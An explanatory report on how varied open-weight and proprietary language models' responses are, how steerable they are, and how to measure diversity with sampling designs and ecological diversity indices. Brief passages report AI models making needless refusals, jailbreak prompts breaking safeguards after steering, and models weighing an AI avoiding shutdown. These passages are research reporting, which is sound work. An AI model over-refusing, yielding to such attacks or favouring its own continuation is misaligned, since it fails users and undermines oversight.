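# How differently open-weight and proprietary language models behave, and what that means for steering them

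## Models, responses and the meaning of steerability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants, coding tools and automated agents all run on such programs, but they answer the same request differently. One assistant might answer a question about medication with a dosage table, while another advises seeing a doctor. If asked again, the first assistant may give a table with different rows. Behavioural diversity is how much responses to the same requests vary in content, form, values or willingness to comply.

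Steerability is how far, and how reliably, someone can move a model's behaviour towards a stated target. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the trained numbers, also called weights, that determine what it does) and then run or alter them. A proprietary model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API). Open-weight models come from many developers, but it takes separate evidence to show that their behaviour varies from model to model, and further evidence to show that they are easy to steer.

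### From a prompt to a response

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction is a probability distribution, which gives every possible next word a probability, and these add up to one. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's running example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model with a toy vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

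To produce text, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, gets a new distribution from the model, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. This process is called sampling. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and everything already written. A prompt (the text a user sends) therefore fixes a distribution over complete responses. The reply on the screen is a single draw from that distribution, so a model often has no single answer to a question.

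Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. Inside the model each candidate word $i$ has a raw score $u_i$, and the software divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the four words above.

| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
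|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Low temperatures concentrate nearly all the probability on the most likely word, and high ones flatten the distribution until every word is about equally likely. At temperature zero the software takes the most likely word each time, which should give the same text on every run but may not. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that graphics processors split and batch the arithmetic in ways that leave small differences between runs. If a word changes early in a reply, so does the context for everything after it.

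Whoever deploys a language model usually places a system prompt before the user's prompt. This is an instruction that sets the model's role and tone, and the user normally does not see it. The system prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude runs to thousands of tokens. Two products that run the same model can behave quite differently because their system prompts differ.

The distribution comes from training. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across billions of words of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, which is not always the same as following the instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from OpenAI's early work in which a model, given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers then turn the base model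 into an assistant through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and more recently also on problems with checkable answers. Post-training strongly shapes the behavior users see, including the refusal of certain requests.

### Where variation comes from

Suppose someone types "What should I cook tonight?" into one assistant and gets lentil soup, then types "Any dinner ideas?" into another and gets pizza. The models may have different tastes, but the answers could also differ for other reasons. The soup may have been chance, and the first assistant might have suggested pizza on a second try. The different wording of the questions may have changed the answer. The settings may also differ. For example, one service could run at a higher temperature or use a system prompt from a health-food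 company.

Repeated sampling, wording, choice of model and deployment settings are four separate sources of variation, which researchers can tell apart by changing one while holding the others fixed. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, do this with questions from an international survey of values. They send the same prompt repeatedly with different random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws) to isolate sampling noise. They then send the same question under thirty variants of the system prompt, and compare the models' average answers. Haase and colleagues give every model every prompt a hundred times, which also lets them detect interactions, where a rewording changes one model's replies but not another's.

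The prompt-sensitivity benchmark *Brittlebench* (2026) uses one run per question and wording, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from any remaining randomness. Its figure for that effect includes both and is therefore an upper bound. Studies that ask each model each question only once have the same limitation but usually don't report it.

Deployment settings are the hardest to hold constant. Haase and colleagues observe that users interact with a service that bundles the model with default sampling settings and system prompts, never with the weights alone. Their study deliberately keeps those defaults, so "choice of model" in their results means choice of the whole bundle. That decision is defensible for comparing services to buy, but it makes the results a poor guide to what training did. Nguyen and Ahmad also warn that a provider can update a hosted model without announcing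 it, so the distribution of its responses can change while its name stays the same.

### Diversity within a model, between models and in the pool

Suppose three models each get the request "Suggest a dinner" thirty times. Model A always suggests lentil soup, model B always pizza, and model C always curry. Within-model diversity, the variation among one model's repeated responses to one prompt, is zero for all three. Between-model diversity, the variation among the typical responses of different models, is as large as it can be with three dishes.

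In another version, each of the three models suggests soup ten times, pizza ten times and curry ten times. Now every model gives varied answers, and no model has a typical answer that sets it apart from the others. The ninety suggestions still include thirty of each dish, so pooled diversity, the variation in the combined responses of all the models, is the same in both versions. But the two versions are very different for a person who has access to only one of the models. Anyone who claims that "language models give diverse answers" needs to specify which of these quantities they mean.

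Dinner suggestions can be counted by dish, but essays and advice don't fall into such obvious kinds, so researchers need a stand-in for meaning. A common one is the embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Jurafsky and Martin show a map of single words in which "sweet" sits near "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried". Each list defines an arrow from a common starting point, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 24. Dividing that by the product of the arrows' lengths, 5 × 5, gives a similarity of 0.96.

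*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses embeddings in this way to measure within-model diversity. It averages the similarity of all pairs among fifty replies to the same prompt and subtracts that average from one. This measure misses any difference that the embedding doesn't capture. "Yes, take both pills together" and "No, don't take both pills together" give a patient opposite advice, but they may well score as very similar because they share a topic and most of their words.

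### What counts as steering

Steering a model means intervening to try to move its behaviour toward a chosen target, such as shorter replies or fewer needless refusals. The intervention can be an instruction, worked examples in the prompt, further training, or a change to the model's internal numerical states while it runs (activation steering). *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two Reddit communities. A model that answers a multiple-choice question with option B switches to A when given examples from a forum for Linux users, and to C when given examples from a Windows forum. In both cases, the new answer is the one the target community would give.

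*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) defines steerability under prompting as the degree to which prompts can shift a model's behaviour from its unsteered baseline. A model that is already agreeable has little room to become more agreeable, so a small shift in that direction doesn't show that the model is hard to steer.

Steerability depends on where the output ends up as well as how much it changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) places texts in a space whose dimensions are measurable attributes, and measures the distance between the text the user wanted and the text the model produced. Suppose a user asks for a passage to be made harder to read, with no change in length. On scales from 0 to 1, the original has difficulty 0.3 and length 0.5, and the target has difficulty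 0.7 and length 0.5. The model returns a passage with difficulty 0.5 and length 0.8. The text has moved 0.36 units, nearly the 0.4 requested, so the model would score well on a measure of change alone. But the text is still 0.36 units from the target, because it covered only half the distance in difficulty and became much longer. The paper calls overshooting or undershooting in the requested direction miscalibration, and unrequested movement a side effect.

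Side effects can be more serious than extra length. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) gives the example of an intervention meant to reduce needless refusals, which may also make the model comply with dangerous requests, either when asked directly or when attacked with prompts built to break its safeguards. Reliability is a separate issue. If a user asks for 100 words and the replies average 100 but range from 40 to 160, the model is steerable on average but not much use to someone with a fixed space to fill.

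Capability is what a model can do at all. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate it from steerability by splitting the gap between a user's ideal output and the one they get into two parts. Suppose the ideal output is worth 10 to the user, the best output the model can produce is worth 8, and the output the user gets is worth 5. Two of the five missing points are a producibility gap, because no prompt could recover them. The other three are a steerability gap, because the model could produce the better output but the user couldn't get it to.

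An odd consequence of this definition, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that can produce only one output is perfectly steerable, since the user always gets the best it has. If steerability instead means movement towards a stated target, the same model is hardly steerable, because its output never changes and so fails for every target but one. Whether variety helps control therefore depends on the definition. This report uses the movement definition from here on.

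### What open weights allow

A person who holds a model's weights can keep one version unchanged for years, choose every setting, and read the exact probabilities of the next word, which a user of a service may have to estimate from samples. They can also fine-tune the model (continue its training on examples of their own) or alter its activations. Miehling and colleagues note that ordinary users often lack the access to weights or internals that fine-tuning and activation steering require, which leaves them with prompting. Some providers narrow this difference by offering fine-tuning on their own servers and exposing a few settings. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on the release of advanced models, proposes tiers instead of a simple choice between open and closed.

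Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people can do this for harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. Whether high steerability is good therefore depends on who is steering. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorized steerability, where builders and users reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorized steerability, where attackers draw out behaviour that the builders disallowed.

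Access does not by itself change how a model behaves, because the same weights under the same settings define the same distribution over responses, whether they run on a laptop or behind a paid service. If open-weight models as a group answer differently from proprietary ones, the cause must be something that tends to vary with access, such as size, training data, post-training or default settings.

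The developer is an obvious candidate for explaining differences in behavior, and it can vary separately from access. Among the twelve models that Haase and colleagues compare, OpenAI supplies the proprietary GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 as well as the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, and Google supplies the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Alibaba and Mistral have also released models of both kinds. Comparing Gemini with Meta's open-weight Llama changes both access and developer, so it can't separate their effects. Comparing Gemini with Gemma keeps the developer constant, though the two still differ in size and probably in much of their training.

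### The question and who needs the answer

Variety in a model's responses is some evidence that a deployed system can be controlled. A model that suggests soup, pizza and curry on different tries can produce all three, so steering it towards curry only means making an existing response more frequent. But a lack of variety doesn't show that a model is hard to steer, since one that suggests soup every time may switch to curry when someone asks for something spicy. Differences between models are weaker evidence still, because knowing that one usually suggests soup and another pizza doesn't tell us whether either can be steered towards something else.

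A person choosing a model for a product wants to know how it will respond to their instructions, and could skip much of the testing if a quick measure of variety predicted this. Someone combining several models so that one catches another's mistakes needs models that don't all fail on the same cases. Ten varied replies from one model may be no substitute for a second model that fails on different cases. Auditors have to decide whether an observed difference comes from the model itself. Nguyen and Ahmad mention developers who check their systems for cultural fairness and policymakers who worry that AI will make cultures more alike. Both could act on a pattern that would have reversed if the prompt's tone had changed.

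## Choosing the models, prompts and samples

The choice of models, prompts and samples determines which explanations a comparison can rule out. Suppose an auditor sends ten questions to last year's open-weight model and this month's proprietary one, and the proprietary model gives more varied answers. The newer model is probably more capable, and it may reason at length before it answers, so the auditor can't attribute the difference to whether the weights are open. Collecting more responses from the same two models wouldn't separate these explanations.

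### Matching the models

Release date is an easily missed confound when comparing open-weight and proprietary models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months that year. Epoch compared models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the world's best model at the earlier date. The average gap between the best open and proprietary models on the same day was 8 ECI points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

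The four-month estimate of the lag may well be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading labs don't always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that poor third-party hosting of open models may inflate the gap measured on private benchmarks. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page lists later estimates of six to seven months for cyber tasks and roughly seven for reasoning about furniture assembly.

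At the frontier, a researcher can match models on date or capability, but not both. Leading models from the same week differ by about 8 points, while equally capable ones come from different months, between which developers may have changed their training data and post-training. Someone choosing a product today should match on date, because those are the models available.

Below the frontier, researchers can match models on both, because developers also sell smaller proprietary models. Pairs from a single developer are best, and Epoch's data include several candidates.

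| Open-weight model | Proprietary model | Release dates | ECI | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | 140.8 and 150.0 | Capability |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 nano | 5 and 7 August 2025 | 140.8 and 141.0 | Training, perhaps size |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-Max-Instruct | 25 July and 24 September 2025 | 145.8 and 144.9 | Reasoning mode, size |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 April and 19 February 2026 | none listed and 156.6 | Probably capability |

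The second row has the closest match. OpenAI released the two models two days apart, and their scores are nearly equal. Choosing the flagship GPT-5 instead would have introduced a nine-point gap in capability. Epoch lists no index score for Gemma 4, so the index can't be used to check how closely it matches Gemini in capability.

The Qwen pair is less well matched than it appears, because the open model reasons before answering and the proprietary one is a plain instruction-following model. Many recent models can answer with or without reasoning, and users often set the amount. Epoch lists GPT-5.2 at five reasoning settings, from none to extra high, and gives all five the same index score. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ in capability at the settings a researcher uses.

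### What each kind of prompt can reveal

Questions with one right answer show whether models fail on the same cases, but they reveal little about taste or values because variation in the answers is mostly error. Open-ended requests, such as Haase and colleagues' request for alternative uses for plastic bottles, leave room for harmless variety. Value conflicts show whether a model complies, objects, or offers something else when a request fits poorly with its training. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) includes one example, a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Somebody then has to classify the responses, and reasonable judges will disagree about some of them.

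Questionnaires avoid that work. They are short and produce numbers, and people have answered the same items. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire answers match the replies it tends to give users. The study used eight open-weight models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss families. Each model answered a long and a short questionnaire about ten basic human values, and a long and a short one about the Big Five personality traits.

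To study realistic behaviour, Song and colleagues used 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with 520 candidate replies from an existing dataset. For that dataset, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. A reply counted towards benevolence, for example, if people's ratings of it correlated with their benevolence scores. For each model, Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of every reply (the logarithm of the model's probability of writing exactly that text) and averaged these over the replies for each value or trait.

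They then compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.74 between the two values questionnaires and 0.77 between the two personality questionnaires. Correlations between questionnaires and replies were lower, at about 0.3 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality. These personality correlations were clearly negative for Gemma 3 27B and the smaller Qwen 3 model.

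The likely reason is that it is easy to tell what questionnaire items measure. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is clearly about agreeableness. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend may measure it too, but less obviously. When Song and colleagues asked the models whether an item measured a given value or trait, the average score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.68 to 0.84 for the questionnaires and 0.10 for the realistic replies. A model that recognises the trait can give consistent and flattering answers even if what it writes elsewhere shows no matching tendency.

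In the last experiment, which bears directly on steering, the researchers told the models to adopt personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person, and compared the shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On the long questionnaire, 62 of 80 shifts matched the direction of the human differences, but they were about three times as large. On the realistic replies, only 40 of 80 shifts matched, no better than chance. Someone who measured steerability only by questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the persona instruction also worked on the realistic replies.

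The reply scores are a less certain measure of behaviour. They use total log-probability, which falls with every added word, so differences in length may explain some of the disagreement. The candidates are also not the models' own replies. For Gemma 3 27B, all ten replies sampled from the model were typically more probable than any of the five candidates. The method needs exact probabilities, so the study covers only open-weight models. To compare them with proprietary models, a researcher generally has to collect actual responses and classify them.

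Forced choices between outcomes have a similar problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models' choices were coherent enough for a single ranking of outcomes to predict 94% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

### The same question inside a different task

Models usually face values questions while writing something for a user. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the question fixed and varied the surrounding task, which they call the deployment context. They tested two Llamas, a Qwen, a Mistral and one proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before it had to pick one of two options.

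The first experiment asked models which of two countries ranked higher on one of six traits, such as better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. The 15 countries formed 105 pairs. Each model received every pair for all six traits, in both orders and all five contexts, with 20 repeats, for a total of 126,000 prompts. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the contexts two at a time to test whether the model's choices differed. They did in 37% of the 300 comparisons.

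To see whether other changes would also alter the model's choices, they ran Llama 3.3 70B again with paraphrased questions and at different temperatures. Paraphrasing changed its choices in 10% of comparisons and temperature in 5%, compared with 37% for context. A 5% significance threshold flags about 5% of comparisons by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. Many studies check their results against a few rewordings, but results that pass this check can still depend heavily on context.

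In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the implied exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there in the school essay, but it did so for no region in the bare question.

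The bare question isn't a neutral baseline either. Compared with its own average, every model leaned towards richer countries when asked the bare question and towards poorer ones in the video script.

These shifts may mean less than they seem to. The instructions forbade ties and refusals, so a model with no preference still had to choose. Trhlik and colleagues also don't separate a change in the model's preference from a change in what it infers the user wants to read, and a good ghostwriter would also adapt to Reddit. They had models write freely on 100 topics too, and scored the texts for emotion and personality. The ranking of the models changed with context, but the typical text differed from a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points.

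Their results also show why models should be matched on capability and reasoning mode. Claude was the most sensitive to context, with differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, against 15 to 22 for the open-weight models. Capability explains this pattern at least as well as proprietary status does, since Claude was the only proprietary model and the least sensitive model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the smallest. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, the median shift in its exchange rates fell from 2.33 times to 1.36.

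### Why one response is not enough

If two copies of a model each suggest soup 60% of the time and pizza 40%, and each answers once, they will disagree 48% of the time. A researcher who didn't know they were copies could mistake this for a difference between models. Haase and colleagues attribute 11% to 34% of the variation in their creative task to repeated sampling of the same model with the same prompt. They suggest that a few samples may be enough to rank Gemini 3 Pro roughly, but that a single sample could make Grok 4.1 look average when it is among the best.

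*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between questions from variation between a model's responses to the same question. For $N$ requests and $K$ responses to each, the uncertainty (standard error) of a model's average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{requests}} + \frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right)}$$

Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests overall, with $V_{\text{requests}} = 0.09$ and $V_{\text{sampling}} = 0.12$. With 50 requests and one response to each, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Collecting 20 responses to each request lowers it to 4.4, and no number of repeats could get it below 4.2. Spreading the same thousand responses over a thousand different requests would lower it to 1.4. New requests therefore make an estimate of an average rate more precise than repeats do. Measuring within-model diversity requires repeats,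 because a single response to a request contains no information about it. When two models answer the same requests, the researcher should also compare them request by request, so that requests hard for both don't add noise.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more items, wordings and repeats shrinks their random effects, but not the effects of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method. To learn how much those choices matter, a researcher has to rerun the study with different ones.

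### Token limits and default settings

Most services let the user cap the number of tokens in a response, but several providers count hidden reasoning towards the cap, so the same cap can leave some models less room to answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a model that uses 900 for reasoning has 100 left for its answer, while a model that doesn't reason has all 1,000. The reasoning model may stop before it reaches a recommendation, and a judge could mistake that for evasiveness. If it reaches the cap before it starts its answer, its replies are empty and therefore identical, which lowers its measured diversity.

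A token cap can change scores by much more than sampling noise does. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a stricter cap of 3,072 tokens cut a model's score on 83 competition maths problems from about 66 to 57, while changing the random seed moved it by about a point. The cap did not change the ranking of the methods, but those were versions of one model. Models from different developers may differ far more in how long they reason, so a cap could change their ranking.

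The remedy is to set the length limit so high that no model reaches it. Services usually report whether a response ended naturally or hit the limit. This is worth checking for every response, as Jalal-Kamali did after finding cut-off answers in a six-model steering test. Minimum lengths can also distort results. In their free-writing test, Trhlik and colleagues requested a new text whenever one was under 1,500 characters. That suited their purpose, but a study of how much models vary would lose its short replies. Missing answers also need counting. Song and colleagues had to drop Gemma 3 4B from the persona test because it so often failed to respond.

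Default sampling settings differ between providers. Jalal-Kamali used every provider's defaults because several services don't let users set the temperature or seed. A difference in how varied the models' outputs are may therefore come from the temperature settings. To check for this, researchers can run the open model both at its own defaults and at the proprietary service's settings, where these are known. Both runs should use the same host, since hosts can run the same weights differently.

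### A small worked design

Suppose a team wants to know whether open-weight models give more varied responses than proprietary ones. It picks one open-weight and one proprietary model each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, matching each pair as closely as possible on date, capability and reasoning mode. It writes 100 prompts, half of them open-ended requests and half value conflicts, and leaves out questionnaires because their results may not carry over to ordinary replies. Each prompt appears on its own, in a work email and in a forum post. If the team samples 20 responses per model to each version of each prompt, it collects 8 × 100 × 3 × 20 = 48,000 responses.

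Fifty requests of each kind is a reasonable minimum. Jalal-Kamali calculates that, with one response per item and a strict significance threshold, 50 items give a 92% chance of detecting a behaviour that one model shows 30% of the time and another never shows. With 20 items, the chance is under 2%.

The team can find out whether gpt-oss-120b varies more than GPT-5 nano on these requests, and whether the difference holds when the context changes. It will see most common answers but few rare ones. An answer a model gives 5% of the time has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 responses, and one it gives 1% of the time has an 18% chance.

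The design supports much weaker conclusions about open-weight models as a group, because the sample size for that question is four pairs, no matter how many responses each model gives. If access made no difference and each pair were equally likely to differ in either direction, all four would still differ in the same direction 12.5% of the time. With six pairs, that falls to about 3%. Even six matching results wouldn't show that access caused the difference, since the two models in a pair still differ in training and often in size.

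These requests also don't measure steerability, because none of them includes an instruction to behave differently. To measure it, the team would have to run every request again with such an instruction and a stated target, which would double the total to 96,000 responses.

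## Calculating how much responses vary

The design above produces 48,000 responses, too many to compare by reading, so the team has to reduce them to numbers. It can sort the responses into kinds and count the kinds, or turn each response into an embedding and measure how widely the embeddings spread. The two approaches sometimes rank the same responses differently, because a model can express one idea in many ways.

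### Counting kinds of answer

Suppose a model gets the request "Write a metaphor about time" again and again. It compares time to a river in 80% of its replies and to a thief in the other 20%. That is two kinds of answer, but a diversity score of 2 would be too generous when most users see the river. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally common kinds of answer that would give the observed diversity. If $p_i$ is the share of replies of kind $i$, then

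$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next answer. Here the entropy is 0.50 and the effective number is 1.65. The effective number would be 2 for an even split and 1 for a model that always chose the river.

Ecologists use the same formula to count species and call it Hill-Shannon diversity. Roswell, in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, describes the effective number of species as their mean rarity. The rarity of an answer is one divided by its share, so the river has a rarity of 1.25 and the thief 5. The effective number is the geometric mean of these rarities, weighted by how often each answer occurs, and it is much closer to 1.25 than to 5.

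Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, apply the formula to the factual claims that models make. They considered counting the distinct claims, but that gives a claim made once the same weight as one made a thousand times. Entropy accounts for frequency, but its logarithmic scale makes it awkward for comparing models. If a model goes from 8 equally common claims to 16, its effective number doubles, while its entropy rises by only a third.

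The effective number doesn't show how the answers are distributed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Among the 617 replies that offered a single metaphor, the river accounted for 85% and the next most common metaphor for 5%, giving an effective number of 1.86. A 69–31 split between two metaphors would also give 1.86, so the effective number alone could easily suggest two main answers. Reporting the share of the most common answer alongside it avoids this misreading.

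The result also depends on what counts as an answer. Another 132 replies, all from five of the 15 models, offered several metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted every metaphor in every reply, the effective number rose to 6.23. A model that often offers several options will therefore look more varied on this count, even if its first suggestion is always the river. The number also depends on how broad the labels are, so merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower it.

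### Separating the models from the pool

Now add a second model. Model A still answers "river" 80% of the time and "thief" 20%, and model B does the reverse. Each has a within-model effective number of 1.65. Equal numbers of replies from both make a pool that is half rivers and half thieves, so the pooled effective number is 2. The between-model effective number is the ratio of the two:

$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{D_{\text{pooled}}}{D_{\text{within}}} = \frac{2}{1.65} = 1.21$$

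*Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components* (Jost, 2007) uses the rule that the within-group and between-group parts of diversity multiply to give the pooled total. With equally weighted models, the between-model part is 1 if all the models have the same distribution of answers, and equals the number of models if no two share an answer. When some models' answers vary more than others', the within-model part is the exponential of the models' average entropy.

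| Model A | Model B | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% river, 20% thief | 20% river, 80% thief | 1.65 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 50% river, 50% thief | 50% river, 50% thief | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Always river | Always thief | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Pooled diversity is the same in every row, but switching from model A to model B changes the replies from mostly rivers to mostly thieves in the first row and makes no difference in the second. Calculating the split requires several replies from each model, because a model that answers only once always has a within-model number of 1.

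### Coverage and rarefaction

Twenty replies may include nearly all the answers a repetitive model gives, but only a fraction of those a varied model gives. With more replies, the repetitive model's effective number would barely change, while the varied model's would keep rising as rarer answers appeared. Wright and colleagues point out that taking the same number of samples from each model therefore makes the less diverse one look better than it should.

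Coverage measures how complete a sample is. It is the share of a model's output that belongs to kinds of answer already in the sample. *Rarefaction and Standardization* gives a handy reading of the remainder: $1-C$ is the probability that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. Nobody knows the true coverage, but the rare answers in the sample allow an estimate. If there are $n$ answers, of which $f_1$ kinds appear exactly once and $f_2$ kinds exactly twice, the estimate is

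$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1/n}{1 + \dfrac{2f_2}{(n-1)\,f_1}}$$

The denominator of the large fraction is usually close to one, so coverage is roughly one minus the share of answers that appear only once.

The formula comes from ecology, and beetle counts show how much it can matter. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses beetles collected at two sites at Osa in Costa Rica. The second-growth sample has 976 beetles of 140 species, and the old-growth sample has 237 beetles of 112 species. The second-growth site is richer on a plain count, but its sample is also more complete. In that sample, 70 species appear once and 17 twice, which gives a coverage of 93%. In the old-growth sample, 84 species appear once and 10 twice, which gives a coverage of 65%, so the next beetle collected there has about a one in three chance of belonging to a species not yet in the sample.

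Rarefaction makes the samples comparable by shrinking the more complete one. Cutting the second-growth sample to 65% coverage leaves about 55 beetles and roughly 30 species, compared with 112 species at the old-growth site, which reverses the ranking. Traditional rarefaction makes the samples equally large instead of equally complete. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) argue that equal coverage gives more robust results than either equal effort or the traditional method.

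Wright and colleagues give each language model the same 200 prompt templates on a topic, split the replies into separate claims, and group the claims that mean the same thing. They then estimate each model's coverage and randomly discard claims until every model's coverage matches the lowest among them.

This can waste a lot of data, since one source with low coverage means cutting all the others down to match it. Wright and colleagues had this problem with the web search results they used for comparison, which had much lower coverage than any model. They didn't cut the models' data down to match, so the diversity they report for search is a lower bound.

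Labelling mistakes can also distort both numbers. Chiu and Chao's *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* deals with DNA-reading errors that create false one-off species and inflate diversity estimates. A labeller who files a single "robber" apart from all the "thief" replies similarly creates a false one-off answer. The effective number goes up, and the estimated coverage goes down because the sample seems to contain more rare answers.

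### Spread among embeddings

Embeddings spare the team from deciding what counts as a different answer. The simplest measure is the mean pairwise cosine similarity, the average similarity over all pairs of a model's $n$ replies to one prompt:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

A value near 1 means that the replies are nearly interchangeable as far as the embedding can tell. Rao's quadratic entropy, or Rao's $Q$, expresses the same information as a dissimilarity. It is how different two randomly drawn replies are on average, where the draw may pick the same reply twice:

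$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

With 50 replies, the mean similarity is $\bar{c} = 1 - \frac{50}{49}Q$. Across 15 models and 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model $Q$ of 0.191, so the mean similarity was 0.805. Researchers dispute whether a similarity above 0.8 means that a model is repeating the same idea.

Rao's $Q$ also splits into parts, but these add instead of multiplying:

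$$Q_{\text{pooled}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}$$

This holds exactly when every embedding has length 1, each model contributes the same number of replies, and $Q_{\text{between}}$ is the average squared distance of the models' mean embeddings from the overall mean. For models A and B, suppose all river replies share one embedding, all thief replies share another, and the similarity between the two is 0.7, so replies of different kinds differ by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Two random replies from model A are of different kinds 32% of the time, so $Q_{\text{within}}$ is 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096. Two random replies from the pool are of different kinds half the time, so $Q_{\text{pooled}}$ is 0.15. $Q_{\text{between}}$ is the difference, 0.054. If both models instead split their replies evenly, $Q_{\text{within}}$ is 0.15 and $Q_{\text{between}}$ is zero.

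These values are hard to judge by eye. If model A always answered "river" and model B always answered "thief", they would never agree, yet $Q_{\text{between}}$ would be only 0.15 on a scale that seems to run to 1. *The partitioning of diversity*, a guide for ecologists, notes that Rao's index often gives a lower between-group diversity than expected. It corrects for this by converting the index into equivalent numbers, as Jost proposed for other measures.

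Published figures may also use different definitions. The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected have a within-model $Q$ of 0.191 and a pooled $Q$ of 0.341, which leaves 0.150, or 44% of the total, between models. But their charts show a between-model value of 0.184, because they rescaled each model's mean embedding to length 1 so that the value would reflect only how far apart the models' average directions are. That is a legitimate choice, but the within-model and between-model values no longer add up to the pooled value.

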